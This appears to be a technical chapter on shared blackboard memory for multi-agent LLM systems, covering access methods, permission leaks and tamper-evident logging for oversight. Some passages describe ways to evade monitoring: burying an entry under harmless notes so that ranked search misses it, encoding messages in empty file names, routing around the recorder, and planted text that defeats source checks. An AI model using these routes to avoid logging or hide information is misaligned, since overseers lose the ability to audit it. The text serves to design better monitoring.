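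Gelernter describes communication in Linda as distributed in space and in time. It is distributed in space because a tuple can come from any process on any machine and go to any other. In most languages of the period, a receiver could accept messages from any sender, but a sender had to name the receiver. In Linda, neither has to name the other. For example, an idle processor executes `in(idle, j: job)`. A process with work to hand out executes `out(idle, k)`, and an idle processor takes job k. If all the processors are busy, the tuple stays in the store until one is free.

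"In time" means that the writer and the reader don't have to run at the same time. A tuple remains until a process removes it, so the writer may finish before the reader starts. Gelernter's example is a reminder service. A user adds a tuple with the date and time, June 5 at 2:50 PM, and the text "Faculty meeting in ten minutes. Beat it." At that minute, the reminder program removes the tuple and prints the text. In Linda, a writer can leave fields open, as a reader can. If the user fixes the date but leaves the hour and minute open, the message can appear at any time that day.

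How a designer builds the store affects what a monitor can observe. Carriero and Gelernter's 1986 version ran on the S/Net, a machine from AT&T Bell Labs with up to 64 computers on one shared line. Every out sent the new tuple to all of them, and each computer kept a full copy of tuple space. A computer could do a read by searching its own copy, but for an in it also had to message the others to delete the tuple. A recording of all the traffic on the line would therefore show every addition and removal, but no reads. CodeCRDT has the same property, since each of its agents reads from its own copy of the document.

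Exact templates suit language models less well than they suit ordinary programs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) points out that agents send each other ordinary language, so a recipient can expect only that a message will have roughly the right form most of the time. A template with the status "done" doesn't match an entry with the status "finished". A designer can enforce the fields, as PatchBoard's kernel does, or loosen the matching. *The Agent Board* (2026) loosens it, presenting its board as a tuple space that matches by meaning instead of structure. Its entries carry an author and stay on the board after someone reads them, and an agent that wants to wait for an entry sets a "watch" instead of blocking.

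### One board read in three ways

Suppose a few agents are organising a one-day conference, and their board has five entries:

| Key | Type | Name | Number | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rooms/a | room | Hall A | 120 | Projector broken, repair on Friday |
| rooms/b | room | Hall B | 80 | Free all day |
| talks/1 | talk | Okafor | 45 | Opening talk in Hall A, with slides |
| talks/2 | talk | Lindqvist | 30 | Discussion after lunch |
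| food/1 | order | Lunch | 95 | Vegetarian, arrives at noon |

An agent that reads the key rooms/a gets only the entry on Hall A. It must already have the key, perhaps from its instructions or from another entry.

An agent reading by pattern can use the template (room, name: text, number: integer, note: text), which matches Hall A and Hall B. In the original Linda, a read would return one of the two, and the agent couldn't control which. If the agent fixes the number at 120, only Hall A matches. To find a room with at least 100 seats, it has to fetch all the rooms and compare the numbers itself.

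Now suppose an agent reads by content and requests the top two results for the query "Can the opening speaker show her slides?" With invented scores of 0.84 for the opening talk and 0.78 for Hall A, the agent receives both entries and can work out that there is a problem. The main attraction of access by content is that it can find entries like the note on Hall A, which has no word in common with the query and which a search for the word "slides" would have missed.

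Then another agent adds a sixth entry, talks/template, with the note "Slide template for speakers is ready". It scores 0.80 on the same query:

| Entry | Invented score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| talks/1 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| talks/template | 0.80 | – | 2 |
| rooms/a | 0.78 | 2 | 3 |
| talks/2 | 0.61 | 3 | 4 |
| rooms/b | 0.47 | 4 | 5 |
| food/1 | 0.30 | 5 | 6 |

The entry on Hall A is unchanged and still scores 0.78, but it is no longer in the top two. An agent that repeats the exact query gets the entries on the opening talk and the slide template, and may well tell the speaker that everything is ready.

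The new entry doesn't affect an agent that reads rooms/a by its key. It doesn't affect a read that uses the template for rooms either, because it isn't a room. If it were, Linda's arbitrary choice among matches could cause a similar problem by returning the new entry instead of Hall A. A read that returns every match avoids this.

A designer could also avoid this in a search by content, for example by returning every entry that scores above 0.75. The search would then return the slide template along with the other two entries, instead of in place of one of them. But the number of results would have no upper limit, so they might not fit in an agent's context window.

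### What this means for oversight

Garnock-Jones credits tuple spaces with excellent visibility, since the current contents of the store show the state of the whole group. He says this holds only if the programs keep no state anywhere else. Agents built on language models normally keep some in their context windows, so a monitor also needs to find out which entries went into which window.

When an agent writes an entry, it is difficult to predict which agents will read it. Carriero and Gelernter regard it as a strength of Linda that a sender doesn't have to know how many processes will read a tuple, or which ones. Their program for multiplying matrices runs unchanged with one worker process or a hundred, because each new worker finds the rows and columns by template. The same feature is a problem for anyone responsible for confidential entries, because the writer can't list who will read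 them.

How hard it is to identify an entry's readers afterwards depends on the type of access. With addresses, a monitor can search the agents' transcripts for the key. With templates, it can check which ones the entry would have matched, though this doesn't show which of several matching entries Linda returned. With a search by content, the query may not resemble the entry at all, as with the slides and the projector, so the monitor would have to recalculate the scores with the same embedding model and the exact contents of the board at the time of the search. A read log that lists the entries each search returned makes this much simpler.

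The dependence on the whole store also weakens the protection of an append-only board, because an entry that can't be removed may still not be found. An agent could hide the broken projector by adding a few harmless notes about slides, and a monitor looking for deletions and edits would find none. A monitor that used a top-k search to look for trouble could miss the entry for the same reason.

Searching by content also complicates permissions. On a board with addresses, the owner can attach a permission to a location, such as a rule that only the finance agents may read keys that start with budget/. A query in ordinary language doesn't mention a location. The search ranks all entries in the store by meaning, so an entry from budget/ can appear in the results unless the software checks the rule for each entry before returning it.

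Gelernter calls Linda "inherently less secure than other languages" because any process can take any tuple it has a template for. His solution was to put permissions on tuple names. Every Linda template must fix the first field, the tuple's name, so the system can check the name before it looks for a match. The system adds a program's identifier to the names of that program's tuples, which keeps other programs out. Where programs need to share a service, such as a disk, the system can let them add requests under a public name but not read or remove them. A "protection filter" then takes each request, checks its sender against an access list, and passes the request on under a private name. These controls don't carry over to searching by content, because a query has no field that is always fixed.

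### Permissions attached to entries

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, attach the permission to the entry itself. Each entry has a scope, which may be one agent, a team, a whole customer account, or a special policy. The rule for reads is short. If agent a performs a read with the result r, then for every entry w with scope s:

w ∈ r ⇒ auth(a, s, G)

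In words, an entry may be in the result only if the system's policies, G, authorise this agent to see entries with this scope. The rule applies however the agent found the entry. A read then has five steps:

1. Find candidates by similarity of meaning.
2. Remove those that the agent may not see.
3. Deal with outdated and contradictory versions.
4. Add information about who wrote each entry and where it came from.
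5. Rank the remaining entries and deliver them.

When the search runs before the permission filter, an agent can miss entries it is allowed to read. Suppose an agent may read entries about rooms but not about talks, and the search on the conference board returns only two candidates, both about talks. The filter removes them and the agent gets nothing, although it was allowed to read the projector entry, which ranked third. Filtering first would return that entry. The problem is rarer when the search returns more candidates.

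Margalit and colleagues tested these ideas on MemClaw, a commercial memory service from Caura.ai, where three of them work. They set up four groups of six agents in one customer account. In each group, one agent wrote two secrets, one for the group and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, making 192 searches. The agent was entitled to the secret in 28 of these searches and not in the other 164.

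A separate test used 40 ordinary facts, each meant for the writer's own group. Three agents from the group and two from outside it searched for each fact. The table also includes a test of direct lookup, in which an agent fetches an entry by its identifier:

| Test | Reader entitled to the entry | Reader not entitled |
|---|---|---|
| Search for secrets | 24 of 28 found it | 72 of 164 found it |
| Search for ordinary facts | 117 of 120 found it | 0 of 80 found it |
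| Lookup by identifier, after a repair | 36 of 36 got it | 0 of 36 got it |

All the searches behind the 72 leaks used a key for the whole customer account and gave the agent's group as a filter, so they measure how well the filter worked, not whether an agent could get past the limits of its own key. The setup implies that in 20 of the 164 cases an agent searched for the private secret of someone in its own group, which a group filter can't stop. Even if all 20 leaked, at least 52 secrets reached agents in other groups.

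Margalit and colleagues say that the filter operates alongside the ranking by similarity. This doesn't explain much, since a working filter would remove a forbidden entry whatever its rank. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 80 searches for ordinary facts, none of which leaked. The paper doesn't report a new test of the search for secrets.

Some agents didn't find entries that they were entitled to see, even though each agent used the text of the secret or fact as its query, which should be the easiest possible search. Margalit and colleagues attribute the three missing facts to similar facts ranking higher. MemClaw returns at most 20 results, so an entry ranked twenty-first doesn't appear. If their explanation is right, the problem in the conference example also occurs in a working service.

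Direct lookup had a different fault. Each agent can have its own key with a trust level, and an agent at level 1 shouldn't be able to read another group's entries, but it could if it had the entry's identifier. The service correctly identified the agent making the request, but the lookup code checked only that the entry belonged to the same customer. The company fixed this the next day. In the repeat test, agents at level 1 got none of the 36 entries from other groups, while agents at level 2, who are allowed to read across groups, got all 36. The service now returns "not found" for a forbidden lookup, so the refusal doesn't reveal that the entry exists.

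Access by address was therefore no safer here than access by content. An agent with an entry's identifier could bypass the scope, because an entry's permission protects it only if every method of reading the store checks that permission.

Similarity also limited the third step, which deals with contradictions. Margalit and colleagues wrote pairs of conflicting statements, such as two different regions for the same computer service. In all 90 cases where MemClaw accepted both statements, it marked the older one as outdated. But an earlier check rejected 206 of the 400 writes as near-duplicates, so they never reached this step. "The service runs in Europe" and "the service runs in Asia" are almost the same text, so their vectors are close together. Margalit and colleagues can't say how many rejections came from this and how many from repetitive test sentences, but a check of this kind can keep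 a correction off the board because the correction's wording resembles the mistake.

In the fourth step, the team wrote 50 chains of four entries, in which each entry after the first named the one it was based on, and the service returned the right writer for every entry. For all of these results, the team tested its own product on a single customer account and did not compare it with a rival system. But it published the record of each test and the two faults it found.

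Other designs limit reads by role. *Always-On Agents* describes one that can grant or refuse access to individual fields, and another that gives each role its own selection from the shared memory, up to a maximum number of tokens. PatchBoard selects fields in a similar way. Its agents don't search the board, which avoids the problem of forbidden search results, but somebody has to decide beforehand what each role will need.

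### Hard cases: files and folders

The Barcelona agents coordinated through files in a repository. File systems are a good test of the three categories because agents can read files in several ways, some of which don't fit the categories neatly.

Keyword search is access by pattern rather than by content, even though the agent searches inside the text, because it matches words literally. *A-RAG* gives its agent both a keyword tool and an embedding tool. Its instructions for the keyword tool recommend short, specific terms such as "Albert Einstein" and give "the person who invented the telephone" as an example of what not to enter. A document about Alexander Graham Bell may not contain those words, but the phrase would be a good query for the embedding tool.

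By the definitions above, plain keyword search is a form of access by pattern. A line matches if it contains the word, regardless of what other files contain. Its pattern is looser than a Linda template, which can't match part of a field. But many search tools rank the files and show only the first few. A common formula, BM25, gives a file a higher score the more often it contains the words in the query, with extra weight for words that are rare in the collection. A new file can then push an old one off the list, just as in a vector search. The new file can also change the old one's score by making one of the query words less rare. Ranking the results and cutting off the list cause this displacement, so a designer can't prevent it simply by avoiding vectors.

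Unranked keyword search is easier to audit, because a monitor can run the same command on the same files and get the same lines. Agents may not lose much by using it. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) compares vector search with grep, a standard command that prints every line containing a given pattern. The agents answered questions about long chat histories, with more and more unrelated conversation mixed in, and were consistently more accurate with grep. The paper doesn't claim that grep is better in general, and its questions often concerned dates and personal facts, which are probably easy to find by searching for exact words.

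An agent can also make up for poorly chosen search terms by trying again. In *Keyword search is all you need* (2026), the agent first prints a description of every file in a folder. It then writes a search command, reads the output, improves its answer, and repeats until it has what it needs or reaches the limit on attempts. The commands give a monitor a fairly clear picture of what the agent was looking for.

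Listing a folder is also access by pattern, because the folder is fixed, the file name is open, and the listing returns every match. An agent that lists rooms/ and then opens rooms/a has read first by pattern and then by address. The categories therefore describe individual reads rather than whole stores. This matters for permissions, as MemClaw's separate faults in search and lookup show.

File names that carry a message are the hardest case to classify. Opening a file by its name is normally access by address. But if an agent creates an empty file called hall-a-projector-broken, another agent can't learn anything by opening it, because it would already need the name, which is the whole message. It learns the message by listing the folder. Whether something counts as an address or as content therefore depends on what the reader supplies and what it receives, not on what the file system calls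 it. Agents used directory names this way on an improvised message board in July 2026.

A monitor can easily overlook a message written in the name of an empty file. A copy of the file's contents would be blank. On Unix-like systems, a rule that stops an agent from opening the file doesn't hide its name, because permission to list a folder is separate from permission to read the files in it. And if the log records only which files the agents opened, it won't show that an agent read the message by listing the folder.

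## What a log of shared memory must record

An investigator can later recover only the events that somebody chose to record, and messages in file names are one example of this limit. On a shared blackboard, the events are writes and reads. The board itself holds the outcome of the writes but no record of the reads.

### Why a copy of the board isn't enough

Take the board for the one-day conference again, and suppose three things happen one morning:

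1. At 9:00, the venue agent writes under rooms/a that the projector in Hall A works.
2. At 9:10, the scheduling agent reads rooms/a and puts the opening talk, which needs slides, in Hall A.
3. At 9:20, the venue agent replaces its entry with "Projector broken, repair on Friday".

At 9:30, the board shows a talk with slides in a hall with a broken projector, as if the scheduling agent had ignored the warning. If steps 2 and 3 had happened in the opposite order, the agent would have ignored it, and the board would look the same.

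A write log shows whether the scheduling agent's booking came before or after the warning. But suppose the agent reads the entry at 9:10, works on the timetable, and writes its booking at 9:25. If the warning was added in between, the write log lists it before the booking, and only a record of the 9:10 read shows that the agent had received the older text.

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, a system for undoing changes to an agent's memory, put the relation between the two in a formula:

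S(v) = snap(e₁, …, eₜ)

The first t events in the log are e₁ to eₜ, and the snapshot S(v) is a copy of the whole memory after those events. Anyone with the log can replay it up to a given moment to get the snapshot, but they can't recover the log from a snapshot, because many different logs lead to the same one.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed overseeing agents by logging how each one manages its memory, and suggested combining the logs of several agents to find undesirable communication between them.

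### Write records

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, survey 71 works on tracing what agents do. They recommend storing every memory entry together with information about its origin and history. For a shared blackboard, five fields matter most:

- The author is the agent that made the change. The software that runs the board should fill in this field, as PatchBoard's kernel does.
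- The time should include a sequence number as well as a clock reading, since clocks on two machines can differ by more than the gap between two writes. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a logging system for agents, number all events with a single counter. They also tag events that ran concurrently, so that nobody mistakes the order in which the log received them for cause and effect.
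- The source is what the entry rests on, such as a tool's output, a document, a user's instruction or another entry. "Projector broken" deserves more trust if it comes from a technician's email than if an agent inferred it from last year's complaints. Wang and colleagues therefore want memory systems to keep raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revisions apart.
- The operation is what the agent did: add, replace, merge, summarise or delete. A merge can turn "Hall A looks free, but ask the venue before booking" into "Hall A is free".
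- The entry replaced is the identifier and version of the text that the new entry supersedes. Without it, an auditor sees two statements about a projector and can't tell whether the later one corrects the earlier one or contradicts it by accident.

Merges like the one in the fourth item are common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of "authority collapse", in which a memory system keeps a claim but drops the source's restrictions on its use. This happened in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model tested. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when the system labelled each stored entry with its source's level of authority.

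Wang and colleagues also list a confidence rating, the reason for an update, and, for a deletion, the later claims and actions that relied on the deleted entry. The last item is hard to supply because it requires lineage, a record of which earlier entries each entry was derived from, and that record must be collected before the deletion.

The fields in a single record aren't all equally reliable. Wang and colleagues distinguish information that the software records as it runs, information that an agent declares about itself, and information that a person or model infers afterwards. The board's software can directly record the author, time, operation and replaced entry, but often not the source. If the scheduling agent names the venue's email as the basis for an entry, that is a declaration, and the agent may have used something else or nothing. If the log doesn't mark these differences, an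 auditor may trust every field equally.

Shah and Kathrotia describe a test on replayed agent runs in which one planted line of text defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on the text's own statement of where it came from, which an attacker could falsify. The fix was to link each tool result to the call that produced it and ignore any statement of origin in the text.

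### Read records

Logging reads is harder, partly because a read leaves the board unchanged. Someone who forgets to log a write can at least find the new entry later. The three types of access also call for different records:

| Type of access | What the record needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By address | Key and version | rooms/a, version 1 |
| By pattern | Template and the match or matches returned | Any room; returned Hall B |
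| By content | Query, version of the index, scores, entries returned, entries that reached the agent's context | "Can the opening speaker show her slides?"; talks/1 at 0.84, talks/template at 0.80 |

For a read by address, the log must record both the key and the version. The key rooms/a held two different texts on the same morning, so an auditor needs the version to look up the exact text in the write log.

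When an agent reads by pattern, the log must record the tuple returned as well as the template, because Linda may return any of several matching tuples. If the read returns every match, an auditor could in principle reconstruct the result by applying the template to the version of the board that the agent read, but storing the result saves that work.

The log must record the most for a search by content, including the state of the index (the store of vectors that the search runs on), the embedding model and the scores. A new embedding model can change the ranking, just as a new entry can. The scores show how close an omitted entry came to being returned, so the log has to include at least the first few entries below the cut-off. In the conference example, an auditor could see from the scores that the agent missed the projector warning by only 0.02.

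Even the search results may differ from what the model receives. A permission filter may remove some entries, and the rest may not all fit in the prompt. If a search returns ten entries and only six fit, a log kept by the search engine will include four that the model never received. The log is better kept in the harness, the ordinary code around a model that runs its tool calls and assembles its prompts. Shah and Kathrotia put one of their logging points there to record a hash of each recalled memory and the decision to admit it.

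The log should also record searches that return nothing. An agent that searched for problems with Hall A and found none acted on different information from an agent that never searched, even though neither received an entry.

A record of each read doesn't show what an agent still had in its context at a later step. As Khan found with S-Bus, agents rely heavily on entries they fetched earlier, but they may have lost some of those entries since. When a context window fills up, many harnesses replace the older steps with a summary, and Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept on average only 17 percent of the user's constraints. The scheduling agent could have received the projector warning at 9:20 and lost it by 9:25. To check this, an auditor needs a log of what each summary kept and dropped.

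Wang and colleagues point out that finding out whether the agent used an entry in its context window takes an experiment, such as rerunning the step without that entry. More detailed logging doesn't show this.

Shah and Kathrotia tested a harness that keeps records of this kind. They ran 240 tasks, half of them with planted faults, such as a false source or a user's constraint missing from a summary. A log of tool calls alone caught 16.7 percent of the violations. Records at every point where information moves into or out of an agent's context, its memory or its environment caught 98.3 percent, with no false alarms. But they chose the six kinds of fault themselves, and several involve the information that their records add. The result therefore shows that the added information helps catch the planted faults, but not how many real failures it would catch.

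### How large a read log gets

Suppose 100 agents share a board. Each makes 50 reads, and each read returns ten entries:

- 100 × 50 = 5,000 reads
- 5,000 × 10 = 50,000 exposures

An exposure here means that one entry reached one agent once. If each agent also writes five entries, the write log has 500 records, so there are 100 exposures for every write.

Storage is the smaller problem. If the log copied the full text every time, at 2,000 bytes per entry, the exposures would take up 100 megabytes. If it stored each text once and referred to it by a 32-byte hash, they would take up 1.6 megabytes. Shah and Kathrotia's records average 524 bytes, so 5,000 of them add about 2.6 megabytes.

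A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 50,000 exposures would need 139 hours to review them all. In practice, a monitor has to ask narrow questions, such as which agents received version 1 of rooms/a and wrote something after 9:20. A program can answer that in moments if the log has separate fields for the key, version, agent and time, but the task is much harder if the log is a long file of text.

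A read log also creates a security risk, because it collects material from every part of the board. Someone barred from reading the finance agents' entries could find them in the log, along with everyone's queries. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping full texts in a separate encrypted or access-controlled store. For identifiers, they suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. An ordinary hash gives short values little protection, since an attacker could hash every likely value and look for a match.

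### Append-only logs, hash chains and Merkle trees

These records help only if nobody has altered the log. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. The paper recommends letting only the agent's runtime write to the log and using append-only or tamper-evident storage.

Linux has a setting that lets ordinary programs add to a file but not change what is already there. The administrator can still switch the setting off, edit the file and switch it on again. If the company that runs the agents is itself under suspicion, an outsider needs a way to detect such edits.

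The hash function SHA-256 turns data of any length into a 32-byte hash. Changing a single letter of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same one.

In a hash chain, every record after the first includes the hash of the record before it. In the conference log, record 2 (the booking) contains the hash of record 1 ("Projector works"), and record 3 (the warning) contains the hash of record 2. Suppose somebody changes record 1 to "Projector broken" to make the scheduling agent look careless. The hash of record 1 no longer matches the one stored in record 2. The forger can correct record 2, but this changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in record 3.

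A forger who changes one record and rewrites every later one can produce a consistent hash chain. The last record is even easier to change, because no later record contains its hash. Someone outside the company who already has a copy of the latest hash can detect either change.

Checking one record against that copy is laborious, because the auditor needs the whole chain from that record onwards. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. Take four entries, A, B, C and D, where H is the hash function and the sign ‖ means that two hashes are joined end to end:

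1. Hash each entry to get h(A), h(B), h(C) and h(D).
2. Hash them in pairs: h(AB) = H(h(A) ‖ h(B)) and h(CD) = H(h(C) ‖ h(D)).
3. Hash the two results together: root = H(h(AB) ‖ h(CD)).

Suppose an auditor received the root last week and now wants to know whether C was in the log then. The operator hands over C and two hashes, h(D) and h(AB). The auditor computes h(C), joins it with h(D) to get h(CD), and joins h(AB) with h(CD) to get the root. If the result matches last week's copy, C was in the log in exactly this form. The two hashes are called an inclusion proof, and they let the auditor check C without seeing A, B or D.

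Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for one of eight entries therefore takes three hashes, and a proof for one of 1,048,576 entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

An operator could still keep two complete logs and show a different one to each of two auditors. Each log would pass every check, so the auditors would discover the fraud only if they compared roots or if each root were published where everyone could see it.

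Techniques for making logs tamper-evident are old, but few agent systems seem to use them. Wang and colleagues found no mention of tamper-evident logging in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. Without it, anyone who relies on the records has to trust whoever keeps them.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined all of these techniques in a prototype of about 1,500 lines. It intercepts each tool call and writes an event with eight fields:

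- the action that the model proposed
- the safety rules that the software checked, and the results
- any human approval
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
- the information that the agent had retrieved, with hashes
- the versions of the code
- for delegated tasks, the agent that made the request

They deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because its form differs between providers, it may contain private data, and some providers may forbid customers from logging it.

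The recorder adds every event to a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree from each batch of 100. It then hashes the tree's root M together with the previous batch's result R:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

This links the batches, so a missing one leaves a visible break. Finally, the recorder publishes Rₜ on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite, while the events themselves stay with the operator.

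To see what each part costs and achieves, Bindschaedler and colleagues added the parts one at a time. They measured speed and size on 10,000 artificial events, and then tampered with the log at ten different positions:

| Version | Median time per event (µs) | Bytes per event | Edits detected | Deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forked logs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
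| With the eight fields | 6.0 | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 | 477 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With published roots | 47.6 | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 90 percent in the third row is nine positions out of ten, because the chain missed the last event, which has no successor. A forked log is a second version that diverges from the original, and only the published roots exposed the fork.

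According to measurements by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes over a plain log. They describe the totals, 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the increase. Both times are tiny compared with the time a model takes to generate a response. The slowest one percent of events take 30 milliseconds, because every hundredth event closes a batch and the recorder must sign a blockchain transaction.

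Publishing 100,000 events would cost an estimated $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Smaller batches cost more but leave fewer events unprotected. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of events that an intruder could still alter without causing a mismatch. A batch of ten cuts this to ten seconds and raises the cost on the cheaper network from $2.30 to $22.95.

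Few blackboards need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage enough for a company that investigates its own agents. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor can use a timestamping service or a shared log to confirm the roots. The blockchain is for parties that end up in a dispute and had not already agreed on anyone they both trust. The comparison is only theoretical, since the paper does not measure the alternatives.

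Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested how easily an investigator can find things in the log. In one planted incident, a text search of the plain log for safety checks returned 79 lines, only one of which was relevant. A search on the structured fields returned only the relevant event. This benefit comes from the fields, not from the hashes. The researchers designed both the incident and the searches, and they acknowledge that a mature audit system would be a stronger comparison than a plain log.

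For a shared blackboard, the prototype covers reads and writes that agents make through tools, but not entries that a harness automatically loads into the prompt, because that involves no tool call. Shah and Kathrotia's harness logs these entries as well. Its median time was 12.5 microseconds for loading material into the context and 15.2 microseconds for a memory write, with records of about 500 bytes each.

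An append-only log conflicts with the need to delete personal data. Agent Flight Recorder handles this by encrypting the events and keeping only hashes and a few details, such as the tool's name and the time, in the chain. To make an event unreadable, the operator has to destroy the key for its whole batch, because anyone who holds that key can recompute the keys to single events. The chain remains intact. Whether this satisfies data protection law depends on the jurisdiction, and Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that it does. In an audit, the operator can use the single-event keys to open, for example, three events out of a thousand and keep the rest closed.

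### ChronoMem and undoing changes

A log shows how a false entry got onto the board, but someone still has to repair the board. ChronoMem is designed for this repair. Whenever an agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem appends the event to a log, stores a snapshot of the whole memory, adds a short description of the change, and moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version. The agent reads only from the version at HEAD.

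A user can undo a change by giving a version number or a request such as "undo the update about the projector". For a request in words, ChronoMem searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, merges the two rankings, and has another model reorder the best candidates. It then restores the chosen snapshot and deletes the later versions.

ChronoMem's weak point is finding the right version. On LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, its first choice was correct for 20.5 percent of requests. On the MemoryAgentBench benchmark, Su and colleagues report 33.4 percent in their results table but 39.4 percent in the text. A sensible interface would therefore show the user the chosen version before deleting everything after it.

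Restoring a snapshot nevertheless worked much better than telling a model to forget. Su and colleagues let agents go through a whole conversation, requested a return to an earlier point, and asked questions about that point. With Qwen2.5-7B, answers on the LoCoMo benchmark scored 38.5 out of 100 after a ChronoMem rollback. They scored 2.8 when the model was only told to roll back and its memory stayed unchanged, and 27.1 with a search for relevant old entries but no rollback.

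With ChronoMem's snapshots, an auditor who finds "version 17" in a read record can load that version and see the board as the agent's search found it. But a rollback deletes the later versions, which removes some of the evidence an investigation needs. The event log should survive, since Su and colleagues describe its events as immutable, but their published procedure has no step that logs the rollback itself. An auditor who replayed every event would therefore end up with a memory that still contains the undone entries. Su and colleagues compare the method to Git's reset command. Git's revert command suits a monitored blackboard better, because it adds a new version that cancels an old one and leaves both in the history.

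Storing the whole memory after every write also takes a lot of space. If 1,000 writes each add one entry, the snapshots contain 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 copies of entries. Snapshots after every hundredth write would contain 5,500 copies, and an auditor would have to replay at most 99 events to reconstruct any version in between. Su and colleagues don't report how much storage or time their method takes.

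They also designed it for the long-term memory of an agent that serves one user, and didn't test it with many simultaneous writers. On a shared board, a rollback would change the entries, but any agent that had already read them, such as the scheduling agent, would still have the withdrawn text in its context window.

Removing the text from the context window may not be enough either, because the computer that runs a model often keeps a cache of its calculations on earlier text. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which cached calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed this every time. After a rollback, a read log would at least show which agents need their caches rebuilt.

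### What the log can't prove

A hash can show whether an entry's wording has changed, but not whether the entry is true. If the venue agent wrote "Projector works" without checking and was wrong, the log preserves the error. Wang and colleagues make the same point about claims that one piece of evidence supports another. A tamper-evident log can show that nobody changed such a claim after it was recorded, but the claim may have been wrong from the start.

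The log also can't show that nothing happened outside it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. If an agent finds a way around the recorder, the numbering continues without a gap, because only events that reach the recorder get a number. Shah and Kathrotia leave two attacks unsolved. An attacker can steer an agent to a channel that nobody logs, or flood the log with so many events that it loses some.

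An intruder who controls the machine can also write false records with correct hashes. Only records whose hashes had already been sent off the machine are safe from later changes. Even if no intruder has tampered with the log, it may not convince outsiders. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares such a log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes for itself. Investigators trust a flight recorder, by contrast, because its manufacturer sealed it and somebody other than the airline controls who opens it.

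By that standard, Agent Flight Recorder is closer to the logbook, since the operator runs the recorder. Special hardware could reduce the operator's control over it. Some processors have a protected area that can prove to an outsider which program is running in it. If the recorder ran there and every tool call had to pass through it, the operator could no longer switch it off unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work and expect some risk to remain, for instance from a stolen hardware key.

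An easier check is to compare the log with records that other people keep. If a mail server recorded a message from the scheduling agent at 9:12 and the agent's log has no such event, the log is incomplete. A perfect match doesn't prove that the log is complete, because the agent may have used channels that neither side records.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article doesn't prescribe a blockchain or cryptographic protection against tampering. Hash chains and published roots therefore go beyond what it requires.

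Whether the duty applies to a blackboard depends on what the agents use it for. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk areas, including recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. The duty would probably cover agents that share a board to screen job applicants, but it would not cover the conference planners. The screening agents' provider would still have to work out whether reads of the board are among the events to record.

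The duty doesn't apply yet. High-risk obligations were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new date for the Annex III areas is 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, machinery and toys, it is 2 August 2028.

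Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the standards are late again. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems used by public authorities have a separate rule. A company that starts selling a blackboard system for recruitment in November 2027 could therefore leave out the Article 12 log until it significantly changes the system's design.

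## Which agent wrote an entry

A log can keep the author field of every entry even if no one has defined "author." One language model can run as many agents at once, several people may use it through the same account, and a copy may take over an agent's role after the agent finishes a task.

### What counts as the same agent

Suppose four entries on the conference board come from agents that all run on the same model. A caterer also uses the board, through its own account with the model's provider.

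| Entry | Running instance | Role | Account | Person who started it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector in Hall A works | 1 | Venue agent | Organiser | Maya |
| Projector broken, repair on Friday | 2 | Venue agent | Organiser | Tom |
| Opening talk in Hall A | 3 | Scheduling agent | Organiser | Maya |
| Lunch arrives at noon | 4 | Catering agent | Caterer | Priya |

The four entries have one author if the author is the model, two if it is the account, and four if it is the instance. None of the four instances had access to another's context window. If the author is the role, the venue agent wrote the first two entries and corrected its own mistake. If the author is the person, Tom corrected a mistake Maya made, and Maya also booked the hall.

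So the false entry about the projector has five possible authors: the model, instance 1, the venue agent, the organiser's account and Maya. An auditor needs to know which instance wrote it to find the right transcript, but a manager trying to establish responsibility needs to know which person was behind it. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's identity over time depends on the level at which somebody picks out "an agent".

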